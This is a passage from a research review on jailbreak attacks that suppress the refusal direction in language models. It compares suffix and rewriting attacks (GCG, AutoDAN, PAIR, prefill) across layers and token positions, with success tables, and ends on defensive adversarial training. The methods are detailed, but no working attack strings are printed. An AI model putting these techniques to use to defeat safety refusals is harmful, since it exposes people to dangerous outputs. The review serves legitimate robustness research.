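Matching the whole activation is stricter than lowering its projection onto r. In the running example, a harmful prompt has the activation (5, 5, 2), and subtracting the difference between the averages, (3, 4, 0), gives the target (2, 1, 2), whose projection is 2. A suffix that produced (2, 1, 9) would also have a projection of 2, so a loss based only on the projection would be the same as for the target. Akar's loss would be 49, because the third number is 7 too high. Matching the whole activation should in principle help preserve the request, which a suffix can otherwise obscure while lowering the refusal signal.

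### Training prompts and test prompts

In his main test on refusal, Akar optimised one universal suffix per model on 22 harmful prompts, one from each of 22 categories, and tested it on 22 new prompts from the same categories. Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B are from 2024, and Qwen3-1.7B is from 2025. The table gives the ASR, with the number of prompts in brackets.

| Model | HarmBench classifier, training | HarmBench classifier, test | Phrases, training | Phrases, test |
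|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 45.5% (10) | 31.8% (7) | 95.5% (21) | 63.6% (14) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 45.5% (10) | 59.1% (13) | 100% (22) | 100% (22) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.4% (8) | 36.4% (8) | 86.4% (19) | 81.8% (18) |

According to HarmBench's classifier, the suffix for Gemma succeeded less often on test prompts than on training prompts, and the suffix for Qwen succeeded more often. Each difference was three prompts, or 13.6 percentage points, which is less than the standard error of about 15 points for a difference between two such rates. Across the three models, the suffixes succeeded on 28 of 66 training prompts and 28 of 66 test prompts.

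The suffixes clearly carry over to new prompts to some extent. Without a suffix, the same classifier labeled answers to only one to three of the 22 prompts as harmful (4.5% to 13.6%), depending on the model. But a real drop of 10 percentage points between training and test prompts could easily go unnoticed in sets this small.

Phrase matching gives a different result for Gemma. The suffix avoided refusal phrases on 21 training prompts but only 14 test prompts, and a gap that large would occur by chance about 2% of the time if the suffix worked equally well on both sets. The suffix may therefore have overfitted to its training prompts, at least in preventing open refusals. On Qwen, phrase matching can't show a gap because both scores are 100%, even though the classifier rejected 12 of the 22 training answers and 9 of the 22 test answers.

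It is also unclear whether the test prompts were fully held out. Akar chose the layers and token positions after comparing the success rates of several combinations, and the thesis doesn't say which prompts he used for that comparison. If they included the test prompts, the test scores are somewhat too high.

### New categories and new models

In a separate test of new prompts and new categories, Akar used sets of 20 prompts, with four categories for training and four others held back. HarmBench's classifier scored the results.

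| Model | Training | Same categories | New categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 45% (9) | 30% (6) | 30% (6) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35% (7) | 45% (9) | 35% (7) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65% (13) | 60% (12) | 50% (10) |

Every suffix worked on some prompts from categories that were not used in the search. Total successes fell from 29 of 60 on training prompts to 27 on unseen prompts from the same categories and 23 on prompts from new categories. We would expect this order if unfamiliar harms are harder to elicit, but the drop from 29 to 23 is only 1.1 standard errors.

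A variant of the method shows a larger gap between training prompts and new ones. Halfway through the search, Akar had another language model rewrite the unreadable suffix as fluent text, then resumed the search from there. With Llama-3.1-8B as the rewriter and Gemma-2-2B as the target, the finished suffix succeeded on 11 of 20 training prompts, 4 of 20 new prompts from the same categories, and 3 of 20 from new categories. This is the clearest sign of overfitting in the thesis as measured by HarmBench's classifier, but it is one result picked from many. The same procedure on Llama-3.2-3B, with GPT-5.5 as the rewriter, succeeded on 9, 9 and 8 of 20 prompts in the same three sets.

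The suffixes succeeded much less often on other models, even though Akar reused the training prompts for this test. On the larger Gemma-2-9B, the suffixes for Gemma-2-2B succeeded on 0 of 22 and 2 of 20 prompts. On Qwen3-4B, those for Qwen3-1.7B succeeded on 2 of 22 and 5 of 20, and 2 of 22 is within the range Akar found with no suffix. Smaller models were not reliably easier to attack. The suffixes succeeded on 7 of 22 and 8 of 20 prompts on Qwen2.5-1.5B, but on only 1 of 22 and 2 of 20 on Llama-3.2-1B.

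### One token, several tokens or the whole prompt

Akar's harmless task, making a model answer English prompts in German, allows a cleaner test of which token positions to use. On Gemma-2-2B, he compared two suffix searches that used the same four layers and the same objective, which was to reach a target cosine similarity between the activations and the edit's direction. The first search measured this similarity only at the last token of the prompt, and the second measured it at all the template tokens after the request. Akar optimised a separate suffix for each of 30 prompts. He counted an answer as German if a language-detection program classified it as German and the text was not just repetition.

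Targeting one token worked on 12 of 30 prompts (40.0%) and targeting several worked on 16 (53.3%), a gap of one standard error. Targeting several tokens also worked more often on refusal, with 5 successes in 22 against 1 in 22 for one token, according to HarmBench's classifier. Phrase matching scored both versions at 100% on refusal, so it did not show this difference.

Unlike the all-position objectives of Cakar and colleagues, this wider objective adds only positions that the suffix can affect.

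In another experiment, Akar placed the optimised text before the request, where it can also affect the request's positions. He compared a target that covered only the template tokens with one that also covered the request, again on the German task with Gemma-2-2B and 30 prompts.

| Strength of the imitated edit | Template tokens only | Request and template tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7% | 23.3% |
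| 2 | 60.0% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 66.7% | 30.0% |

At the weakest strength, the results for the two targets differ by two prompts. At the other strengths the wider target did much worse, by 3 standard errors at strength 3. Dilution could explain the gap, since most of the terms in the wider target come from the request's tokens, which may matter less for the language of the answer. Positions that the text cannot reach don't explain it. But widening the target also changes the edit that the suffix imitates, and Akar didn't report how often the wider edit produces German when applied directly.

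Together, these small experiments suggest that it is better to target more than the last token but not the whole prompt. Only the first has a counterpart experiment on refusal.

### How good the imitated edit is

A suffix that imitates an edit will probably do only about as well as the edit itself, so Akar applied the edits directly to Gemma-2-2B, at the same four layers and template tokens. The German edit worked on 90.0% of prompts. The refusal edit worked on at most 50.0% (11 of 22), as measured by HarmBench's classifier, and making it stronger eventually lowered the success rate to 40.9%.

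So part of the weakness on refusal comes from the target. Closely matched activations also don't guarantee a harmful answer. Akar found no strong difference between the two tasks in how far the loss fell during the search, even though their success rates differed greatly.

A suffix can score higher than the edit because it also changes activations that the objective doesn't include. By phrase matching, the universal suffix for Gemma scored 95.5% on its training prompts, while the edit scored 81.8%. By HarmBench's classifier, the suffix had 10 successes and the edit had 11.

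Suffixes optimised separately for each prompt did worse, with 6 successes in 22. This is surprising because a suffix that only has to work on one prompt should be easier to find than one that has to work on all of them. Summing over many prompts may smooth the search, or the two results may differ by chance.

Akar also compared the separately optimised suffixes with GCG's original objective and gave both the same amount of searching.

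| Model | Judge | Output-based GCG | Edit-matching suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | HarmBench classifier | 13.6% (3) | 27.3% (6) |
| Gemma-2-2B | Phrases | 36.4% (8) | 90.9% (20) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | HarmBench classifier | 50.0% (11) | 40.9% (9) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Phrases | 100% (22) | 90.9% (20) |

The activation-based objective scored higher than GCG on Gemma but lower on Qwen. Doubling the length of its search raised its score on Qwen to 54.5%, slightly above GCG's, but GCG's search was not extended. The only large difference is in the phrase score on Gemma, and most of the additional answers counted there did not pass the classifier.

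### From one layer to three

Akar took the cosine objective from subspace rerouting, an earlier attack from Winninger, Addad and Kapusta's *Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models* (2025). The attack searches for a suffix that moves the last token's activation out of the region typical of harmful prompts and into the region typical of harmless ones. One version defines the regions by the refusal direction. Another trains a linear probe at each targeted layer to tell the two kinds of prompt apart, and lowers the probability that the probe assigns to "harmful".

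They used the probe version to vary the number of layers in the objective on Llama 3.2 1B, a 16-layer model from 2024.

| Targeted layers | Success |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0% |
| 5 and 14 | 54% |
| 5, 10 and 14 | 100% |

When the suffix targeted only layer 5, it succeeded at that layer, but the probes at later layers soon classified the activation as harmful again and the model refused. Self-repair would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary attention, since later layers can still attend to the request at positions before the suffix.

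The trend is steep, but the experiment changes the depth of the targeted layers as well as their number. Layer 5 is less than a third of the way through the model, where activation edits also did poorly in larger models. Layer 10 is a little past the middle, where they tended to do well. Winninger and colleagues report no run with layer 10 alone or layer 14 alone, so one well-placed layer might have been enough. They say they did not compare enough strategies to draw a conclusion.

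It is also unclear what counts as a "success" here. Winninger and colleagues describe moving the activations as a proxy for jailbreaking, and they don't report the number of attempts or mention a judge for these three figures. In their main results, which do use a judge, the probe version reached 88% on the same model.

| Model | Probe objective | Refusal-direction objective | GCG | No suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
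| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 91% | 95% | 85% | 12% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 88% | 53% | 6% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 80% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 84% | 54% | 53% | 0% |

These attacks targeted two to five layers, depending on model size, and used a new suffix for each prompt. The judge combined a filter for refusal phrases, a language model, and manual checks of ambiguous cases.

Akar could not reproduce the reported success rates. When he rescored the paper's outputs with his own classifier, the rates were substantially lower, which he attributes to the choice of judge. His own run of the last-token version on Gemma-2-2B had 1 success in 22 according to HarmBench's classifier, compared with 54% in the table, though his prompts and setup were different.

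Winninger and colleagues report that many suffixes produced useless answers that looked like compliance, in which the model talked about bombs and then wrote a Python class named "Bomb". They attribute this to their probes, which they had trained mostly on requests about hacking. The suffixes had moved the activation across the probe's boundary partly by turning the request into a programming exercise.

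### One site, early or late

In *Refusal Before Decoding*, Collu, Conte and colleagues (2026) tested an objective that is local in both layers and positions. They modified AutoDAN, an attack that starts from a handwritten jailbreak text and repeatedly swaps words and reorders sentences. AutoDAN normally keeps the versions that make the model most likely to open its reply agreeably, but they kept the versions for which a probe at one layer and the last token gave the lowest probability of refusal. They ran the attack separately on each of 100 harmful prompts, with GPT-5-mini as the judge.

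On Qwen-3.6-27B, a 64-layer model from 2026, the chosen layer made a large difference.

| Search guided by | ASR |
|---|---|
| Nothing (starting text only) | 0% |
| The model's output (ordinary AutoDAN) | 89% |
| Linear probe at layer 1 | 32% |
| Linear probe at layer 10 | 82% |
| Linear probe at layer 32 | 73% |

In a recent model much larger than those in Akar's experiments, a single site at layer 10 was almost as good a guide as the full output. The failure at layer 1 fits the expectation that very early layers hold too little of the signal to attack. The gap between layers 10 and 32 is less certain, because a slightly more complex probe scored 79% at layer 10 and 82% at layer 29.

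On two smaller models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B, even layer 1 gave an ASR of 93% or more. When Collu and colleagues reversed the objective, so that the search kept the texts with the highest predicted probability of refusal, the success rates changed by at most 7 percentage points. On those models, the success evidently came mostly from random rewording and had little to do with the internal target. They did not report the reversed test for the 27B model, where it would have been most valuable.

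The attack also makes many attempts on each prompt. In every round, it runs its best candidates through the whole model, and it stops as soon as the judge accepts an answer. An ASR of 82% therefore means that the search found a working text for 82 prompts. Collu and colleagues did not test those texts on new harmful prompts, but they did try them on other models. Texts found with the layer-10 linear probe on Qwen-3.6-27B succeeded for 74% of prompts on Llama-3.2-3B and 50% on Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B, compared with 66% and 27% for ordinary AutoDAN.

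### Every layer at the last token

The strongest held-out results come from an objective that covers every layer but only the last input token. Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, add the squared projections at that token to GCG's usual loss:

loss = −(1 − β) × log-probability of the target answer + β × sum over layers of (x·r)²

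Here β sets the balance between the two terms. Huang and colleagues take r from one layer and use it at every layer, measuring at several points inside each. The target answer is what the model itself writes when they edit out its refusal direction.

On Llama 3, GCG alone succeeded on 2% of 50 AdvBench requests when each had its own suffix, as judged by Llama Guard 2. The combined objective, which adds a second term, raised the success rate to 50% with a stock target phrase and 58% in its best version.

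Cakar and colleagues' Token objective has nearly the same scope, but it scored 0% on held-out prompts under HarmBench's classifier. The main difference is that Token has no output term. An output term that targets a specific answer may keep the model on the subject while the other term suppresses refusal. But the two studies used different models, judges and search lengths, so this explanation is only plausible.

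Huang and colleagues optimised each suffix on a single request with Llama 3, then looked for the one that worked best across requests. They tested generalisation on 50 held-out AdvBench requests and on HarmBench, which they consider further from the training data. The scores below are the best they report for a single suffix on each target model. All four models date from before 2025. When the attacker could try 50 suffixes instead of one, the HarmBench scores rose to between 65% and 100%.

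| Target model | Held-out AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 90% | 88% |
| GPT-4o mini | 86% | 73% |
| o1-mini | 54% | 43% |
| Llama 3 with a safety defence called circuit breakers | 74% | 25% |

Unlike Akar's suffixes, these worked on several models the attacker had not used. Success fell by very different amounts on the less familiar prompts. Neither column is a training score, and the drop could be partly because HarmBench's requests are harder. In the study by Nanfack and colleagues, Llama Guard 2 counted answers that only repeated "Sure" as successful attacks, so the absolute rates may be too high.

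Huang and colleagues also found the same odd result as Akar, on a larger scale. When they used each of 50 ordinary GCG suffixes on the request it was made for, 34% succeeded on Llama 2. The best of those suffixes succeeded on 88% of all the requests. That figure is somewhat inflated because they chose the best suffix using the same requests, but even the average suffix did better across all requests than on the one it was made for.

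Part of the reason is luck in the search. When they restarted GCG ten times with different random seeds, the number of requests each suffix worked on varied considerably. This variation is direct evidence for the concern about comparing scopes with a single suffix each.

### The comparison nobody has made

None of these studies varies only the scope and also measures the gap between training and held-out prompts. Akar measures the gap, but always targets the same four layers and template tokens. He also compares positions, and Winninger and colleagues compare one, two and three layers, but these experiments use a separate suffix or prefix for each prompt, so they have no held-out prompts. Huang and colleagues use held-out prompts, but with only one scope. Cakar and colleagues come closest, with universal suffixes at five scopes, but they report scores only for held-out prompts.

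The easiest next step would be to test Cakar and colleagues' finished suffixes on the prompts used to optimise them. If the global suffix also led by 7 points on those prompts, it would be a better suffix overall. If it led only on held-out prompts, its wider objective would be reducing overfitting.

Such a test would need far more prompts than Akar had. It compares two gaps, each the difference between two success rates. If all four rates are near 40% and each comes from n prompts, the standard error is approximately:

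standard error = √(4 × 0.4 × 0.6 / n)

With 22 prompts per set, the margin of error is 21 percentage points, so only a very large effect of scope on generalisation would be detectable. With 400 prompts per set, it falls to about 5 points, which is small enough to detect a 10-point difference if the researchers also average over several suffixes for each scope.

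## Measurements of what successful attacks change inside the model

Until someone makes that comparison, researchers can study scope by taking successful attacks that were designed without regard to it and measuring which activations they change. If success correlates with a change at one site, that favours a local objective, whereas a correlation with changes throughout the forward pass favours a global one.

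These measurements are easy to misread because the residual stream carries every change forward to later layers. In the five-layer model, the projections after successive layers are 0, 1, 4, 6 and 7. If an attack stops only layer 3 from writing, they become 0, 1, 1, 3 and 4. Three of the five projections fall, although the attack changed the output of only one layer. A drop at many layers can therefore have a local cause, and an intervention is needed to determine whether it does.

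### One suffix on Qwen 1.8B

Arditi and colleagues studied a single suffix that bypasses refusal in Qwen 1.8B, a small chat model from 2023. They took 128 harmful requests that the model refused and ran each one alone, with the suffix, and with a random string of the same length. The random string controls for the effect of appending any text. At each layer, they measured the cosine similarity between the last token's activation and the refusal direction.

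The similarity was very high for the plain requests and stayed high with the random strings. With the adversarial suffix, it dropped sharply to about the level of 128 harmless requests. The change at the last token was therefore spread across layers, and it brought the similarity near the harmless level that Marshall and colleagues recommended as the target for edits.

Cosine similarity is the projection divided by the activation's length, so it can fall without any loss of refusal signal if the activation gets longer. In the running example, the harmful activation (5, 5, 2) has a projection of 7 and a cosine similarity of 0.95. If a suffix changed the activation to (5, 5, 12), the similarity would fall to 0.50 but the projection would still be 7.

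A second measurement addresses this concern. Arditi and colleagues found the eight attention heads that write most strongly along the refusal direction at the last token, and projected their outputs onto that direction. The suffix greatly reduced these projections. It also shifted the heads' attention from the request to the suffix, much more than random strings did.

This suggests that the change spans many layers but few token positions. Any refusal signal at the request's own tokens remains, but it apparently no longer reaches the last token.

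These findings are all correlational. A causal test would force the heads' attention back onto the request and check whether the model refused again. Arditi and colleagues also note that they analysed one suffix on one model, so another suffix might work differently.

### What predicts success on other prompts

*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment. The researchers ran GCG with 100 random seeds on each of 100 harmful prompts, which produced 10,000 suffixes per model. They tested each suffix on the 99 prompts it was not optimised for, a total of 990,000 prompt-suffix combinations per model. They used Llama 3 70B as the judge, which agreed with human labels 98.65% of the time in a validation test.

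They measured three quantities, all at one layer and the token that ends the instruction. Writing x for the activation without a suffix and x_s for the activation with one, and leaving out a constant factor, these are:

- prompt alignment: x·r
- suffix push: x·r − x_s·r
- orthogonal shift: the length of the change in the part of the activation at right angles to r

Suppose a suffix changes (5, 5, 2) into (2, 1, 9). The prompt's alignment is 7 and the new projection is 2, so the push is 5. The part at right angles to r changes from (0.8, −0.6, 2) to (0.8, −0.6, 9), so the orthogonal shift is 7.

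The researchers then estimated how strongly each quantity predicts success. In the table, a coefficient of 1 means that raising the quantity by one standard deviation multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. The "combined" columns come from a statistical model that includes all three quantities and their interactions. Asterisks mark coefficients that are not statistically significant.

| Model | Push alone | Alignment alone | Push, combined | Alignment, combined |
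|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2.59 | 0.31* | 3.05 | −1.29 |
| Vicuna-13B | 2.87 | −1.54 | 3.45 | −4.85 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3.56 | 0.08* | 3.61 | −1.38 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.28 | 0.07* | 1.06 | −0.18* |

Push predicted attack success on all four models, which date from 2023 and 2024. Considered alone, a one-standard-deviation increase in push multiplied the odds of success by between 3.6 and 35. Alignment considered alone mattered only for Vicuna, but in the combined analysis it also lowered the odds of success on Qwen and Llama 2.

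Arithmetic probably explains the difference. The projection that remains after the attack is the prompt's initial alignment minus the push, so when two prompts receive the same push, the more aligned one keeps more of the refusal signal. For example, a push of 5 takes a prompt from 7 to 2 and another from 10 to 5.

Orthogonal shift was a weaker predictor. In the combined analysis, a larger shift raised the odds of success on Qwen and Llama 3.2 and lowered them on Vicuna and Llama 2. Similarity in meaning between the original prompt and the new one also predicted little, which weakly suggests that attackers could get a suffix to work on unfamiliar categories of harm.

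Measurements at a single site can predict success on new prompts quite well. The combined analysis explained between 50% and 69% of the variation on three models, though only 19% on Llama 3.2. This doesn't show that the change is local, because when Ball and colleagues compared the three most successful suffixes with the three least successful, the successful ones reduced similarity to the refusal direction much more across layers. The chosen site may predict success because it reflects a drop that also occurs elsewhere.

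They followed up the correlations with two interventions, both of which had small effects. In one, they reworded each prompt ten times and checked whether changes in alignment went with changes in attack success rate. The correlations had the expected sign but were only −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2. Rewording also changes many things besides alignment, so this is not a clean causal test.

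The other intervention added a reward for push to GCG's loss on Llama 3.2. The ASR rose from an apparent baseline of 1.38% to 2.14% at the best of six strengths, but some strengths did worse than the baseline. A reward for orthogonal shift raised the ASR from 1.45% to 2.65% at the weakest strength and cut it to 0.10% at the strongest. Optimising for these quantities can therefore help, but the gains are much smaller than the correlations might suggest. Choosing the best of six strengths also makes the result look better than it is.

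Huang and colleagues obtained a much larger gain by adding a refusal term that covered every layer at the last token. They used a different model, judge and test, so the term's scope may not explain the larger gain.

### Heads that lose the signal and heads that keep it

A successful attack can also leave much of the harm signal in place. In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) studied individual attention heads in Llama-3-8B (2024) and Llama-2-7B (2023). They applied several kinds of attack, including GCG and AutoDAN, and kept only pairs in which the model refused the plain request and complied with the attacked version. About 10,000 attack samples yielded 176 such pairs for Llama 3 and 378 for Llama 2.

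They traced the refusal direction back from a middle layer through the heads before it, to estimate how much each head contributes. They then compared the contributions on harmless, harmful and attacked prompts. In Llama 3, they classified 416 heads:

| Effect of the attack on heads that respond to harm | Heads in Llama 3 |
|---|---|
| Little change | 80 |
| Contribution fell | 21 |
| Contribution rose | 17 |

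More than 60% of the heads whose contribution fell were in the first four layers, while those whose contribution rose were mostly in middle layers. Llama 2 showed a similar pattern. Both groups of heads responded similarly to the request's own tokens, so the difference came from the text the attack added.

In later middle layers, the average size of the heads' signals fell under attack by 44% on Llama 2 and 28% on Llama 3, based on the researchers' reported values. They averaged absolute values, so a head whose output strongly opposes refusal counts the same as one whose output strongly supports it. The percentages may therefore understate how much of the refusal signal was lost.

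These comparisons are correlational, but Yin and colleagues also ran a causal test. On plain harmful requests, they subtracted a fixed amount of the refusal signal from some of the heads that attacks had weakened, at the token that ends the instruction. Editing eight heads raised the ASR from about zero to 95.0% on Llama 3 and 81.6% on Llama 2. The same edit to about 20 random heads gave ASRs of 4.0% and 10.2%, respectively. The paper's main text reports that sample answers stayed coherent and on topic, but it does not name the judge.

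This is some of the best evidence that a local attack can be enough. The edit covers one token position and a few heads, whereas the one-layer edits described earlier applied to every token. It also worked mainly in early layers, where one-layer transport edits did poorly on larger models. An edit that only removes the existing signal has little to remove that early. Subtraction probably works there because it can push the signal below zero, and the residual stream carries the negative amount to later layers.

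Yin and colleagues showed that weakening those heads is enough to cause compliance, but they do not claim that real attacks work only by weakening them. An actual suffix also changes many other things, any of which might contribute.

### Features that other features suppress

*Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* examines features, smaller components that a separately trained network finds in the model's MLP computations. One feature's output can suppress another feature by lowering its activation. A safety feature may therefore have low activation because the prompt does not call for it or because other features are suppressing it.

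The researchers used PAIR to see which of these happens under attack. In PAIR, one language model keeps rewriting a request, for example as fiction or technical documentation, until another model complies. PAIR changes the whole prompt, so the results may not apply to attacks that only add a suffix.

Ten safety features were compared on the refused prompt and on its successful rewrite in each of three instruction-tuned models. In Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B, the activations of six features fell and four rose. In Qwen3-1.7B, eight fell and two rose. One feature's activation in Qwen3-8B fell from 44.1 to 19.9, while the suppression acting on it more than tripled.

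Measuring a change in a feature's activation does not show that the change matters to the attack's success. In Gemma-3-4B, ablating one feature turned 82.5% of refusals into compliance, more than ablating any other feature tested, yet that feature's activation was 16% higher on the successful rewrites. An attack can evidently succeed without weakening the feature whose removal turns the most refusals into compliance.

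The causal test kept the prompt fixed and scaled the activations of the features that suppress a chosen safety feature. The language model Gemini 3.0 Flash judged the answers.

| Change | Safety feature's activation | Refusals that became compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressing features × 2 | −24% | 9% |
| Suppressing features × 4 | −35% | 18% |
| Suppressing features × 8 | −42% | 29% |
| Random features × 8 | −6% | 5% |

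Stronger suppression can therefore cause compliance. The evidence is weaker that the chosen feature is responsible, because the amplified features probably also affect others, including other safety features. The random features control for the size of the disturbance but not for these side effects. Refusal seems to depend on several features at once, as the experiment on restoring single features also suggested.

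### One vector that undoes many jailbreaks

Different attacks might still cause a similar overall change. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) tested this in *Understanding Jailbreak Success* on seven models from 2023 and 2024, with jailbreaks ranging from role-play to GCG suffixes. For each type of jailbreak, they measured activations at a middle layer, on the last token of the instruction, and averaged the difference between the jailbreak and the plain request. The result is a jailbreak vector, which points from the plain request towards the jailbreak.

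In the four models that were easier to jailbreak, vectors from different jailbreak types had average cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.66. Control vectors for happiness and for an unsuccessful jailbreak were much less similar to them.

To test causation, the researchers reran successful jailbreaks while subtracting a vector at one layer and every token position. Llama Guard and human readers judged the answers. On the same four models, the average attack success rate (ASR) fell from 100% to between 0% and 14%, depending on the vector, whereas subtracting a random vector of the same length left it at 57% to 71%. A vector derived from one type of jailbreak often stopped other types too. On Qwen1.5 14B, the subtraction worked much less well in early and late layers.

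Editing one layer can therefore reverse attacks that may have changed the whole forward pass, but it may not do so by undoing the changes they made. Jailbreak vectors mostly point away from the harmfulness direction, so subtracting one also pushes the model towards refusal. The edit also damages ordinary answers, which is another reason for caution. On Qwen, accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell by 16 percentage points.

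The researchers partly tested this explanation by removing the harmfulness direction from the vectors, which made them less effective. The average ASR rose from 2% to 48% on Vicuna 13B, for example, but only from 5% to 7% on MPT 7B. Harmfulness suppression therefore explains much of the shared effect on most models, but not all of it.

A larger drop also didn't reliably mean a higher success rate. The two jailbreaks that tended to reduce similarity to the harmfulness direction the most, one that adds distracting tasks and one that asks for poems, were not the most successful. In the separate comparison between suffixes, push was the best predictor of success overall, but a measure that ranks suffixes well may rank other kinds of attack badly.

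### An attack that leaves the prompt unchanged

In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the first few words of the model's answer in an agreeable tone and lets the model continue. Because the answer comes after the prompt, the attack cannot change the prompt's activations. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, used this attack to study what happens when the harm signal is fully intact.

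On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model from 2024, the attack reduced refusals from 100 to 3 out of 100 harmful prompts, as judged by phrase matching. A linear probe at the last prompt token gave the prompts with compliant answers an average harm score of 0.975, about the same as for refused prompts. Kwon points out that this signal survives because of the architecture, so its survival is not a discovery. It still shows that an attack can succeed without suppressing refusal anywhere in the prompt.

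Kwon then tried to restore refusal by editing one layer at different positions in the answer. One edit added the harm direction, and the other added the average difference between the model's activations when it refuses and when it complies under the attack.

| Positions edited | Refusals, harm direction | Refusals, full difference |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the answer only | 9% | 13% |
| First half | 42% | 74% |
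| Whole answer | 41% | 78% |

Adding the harm direction to the second half alone restored only 6%, even at double strength. Random vectors restored 14% in a related test of the harm direction and 0% in the test of the full difference.

This is one of the few causal comparisons that keep the layer and the edit fixed and vary only the positions. Editing one position was not enough, and editing every position worked no better than editing the first half. The total amount of change doesn't explain this, because adding the harm direction at half strength over the whole answer restored no refusals, although it applied roughly the same total change as full strength over the first half. However, the experiment restores refusal instead of removing it, so an attacker might need to edit a different range of positions.

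Kwon also disabled parts of the model to see whether any were necessary for refusal. Disabling any one of the 336 attention heads made no difference. Disabling attention in the first layer, or in every layer, removed all refusal phrases, but only because the model produced gibberish. With all attention disabled, it repeated the same string whatever the prompt. Phrase matching alone would have scored this as a completely successful attack.

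The results for single heads are compatible with the finding that eight heads were enough in Llama 3. Other heads may compensate for the loss of one head but not of eight, and the two studies used different models and edits. Kwon's study is a single-author preprint, and its detailed experiments cover only two small models, so its findings on positions need replication on larger ones.

### Why one target may not suit every prompt

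One site or direction may work for most requests, but others may depend on something else. Joad and colleagues measured separate refusal directions for eleven sets of prompts and found that some pairs were nearly perpendicular. They then took a direction derived from safety-related prompts, ablated it at every layer, and used WildGuard, a trained classifier, to detect refusals.

Refusals of harmful requests fell sharply, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete, impossible to answer, or beyond their abilities, or that treated the model as a person. A direction computed from a mixture of all eleven sets suppressed refusals much more broadly.

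This result is less of a problem for jailbreaks than the different directions might suggest, because one safety direction worked across several kinds of harmful request and the remaining refusals were mostly for requests that an attacker has little reason to make. An attack built from a narrow set of prompts may miss some refusals, but there is stronger evidence that it fails on refusals unrelated to safety than that it fails on other categories of harm.

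These experiments also varied the direction but not the site. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, the study that split Gemma-2-9B's refusal direction into components, gives more direct evidence about the choice of layer. It found that two components respond to ablation at different layers, so an edit at one layer could weaken one and miss the other.

If harmful requests rely on these components to different degrees, the best layer to target would vary from prompt to prompt, and an objective covering a few layers would be more reliable than one aimed at a single layer. One could test this by finding the most effective layer for each category of harm, then trying it on held-out prompts from the other categories.

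## What defensive training shows about local and global suppression

Developers can make a model harder to attack by attacking its activations during training. Like attackers, they must choose between local and global attacks. The trained model's resistance to other attacks is indirect evidence about which scope matters.

### Training a model to refuse under attack

This kind of training alternates between two steps. A simulated attacker first disturbs the activations on a harmful request so that refusal becomes less likely. Training then adjusts the weights so that the model refuses anyway. Writing θ for the weights and δ for the disturbance:

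minimise over θ: the largest value, over all allowed δ, of loss(refusal | activations + δ)

The loss is low when the model gives a refusal a high probability. Researchers usually limit the length of the disturbance δ, because a large enough one could make any model produce anything. They add the disturbance only during training.

Latent adversarial training uses gradients to search for a harmful perturbation δ on each example. Another method takes less compute because it skips this search and removes the refusal direction instead.

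If training always cuts the signal after layer 3 of the five-layer model, layer 4 can learn to write it again, which is learned self-repair. That defence fails against an attacker who also cuts after layer 4. If training cuts after every layer, writing the signal along r again doesn't help, so the model has to express refusal along another direction. Global training should therefore protect better against global ablation than local training, although an attacker may be able to find the new direction.

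### One layer or four

In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) disturbed one layer at a time. They tried different layers and settled on fairly early ones, such as layer 4 of 32 in Llama-2-7B-chat. Early disturbances may be the most useful to train on because the residual stream carries them into all later layers. A defence that is local to one layer can therefore train most of the model.

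They report that the method is sensitive to the choice of layer. They tested it on hidden triggers planted in the model and on forgetting harmful text, but not on jailbreaks.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, did test jailbreaks. Their simulated attacker tries to produce a specific harmful answer by disturbing four layers, only at the prompt's token positions. They say that disturbing several layers typically worked better than disturbing one, but give no figures. The size of each layer's disturbance was limited separately, so four layers may have allowed a larger total disturbance than one. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) adds random noise only at the layers where noise had harmed safety most.

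Sheshadri and colleagues compared their defence with ordinary refusal training on Llama 3 8B, using a grader based on GPT-4o to judge whether attacks succeeded. PAIR, an attack that keeps rewriting a request, had a success rate of 3.3% against their defence and 14.3% against refusal training. The rates were 6.8% and 13.5% for prefill attacks, and 0.9% and 3.9% for GCG. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, was also lower with their defence, at 61.3% compared with 63.9%.

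This defence also disturbed the token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, so its results can't be attributed to the four layers alone. On Llama-2-7B-chat, a version that disturbed only the embeddings already held PAIR to 3.0%, prefill attacks to 4.3% and GCG to 1.9%. Adding the four layers improved the average further, though these low rates left little room for improvement.

### Removing the refusal direction from most layers

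In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) replaced the search with directional ablation. They first checked that ablation is a reasonable stand-in for real attacks. They took successful prompts from four text attacks, including GCG and PAIR, and reset the activations' projection onto the refusal direction to its average on plain harmful requests. The attacks then succeeded far less often, according to HarmBench's classifier.

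They also claim that ablation approximates the worst possible disturbance, because the refusal direction from the last few layers did more damage than nearly all of 99 random directions. This is weak evidence, since a random direction among thousands rarely affects refusal, and a search could find something worse than any of the 99.

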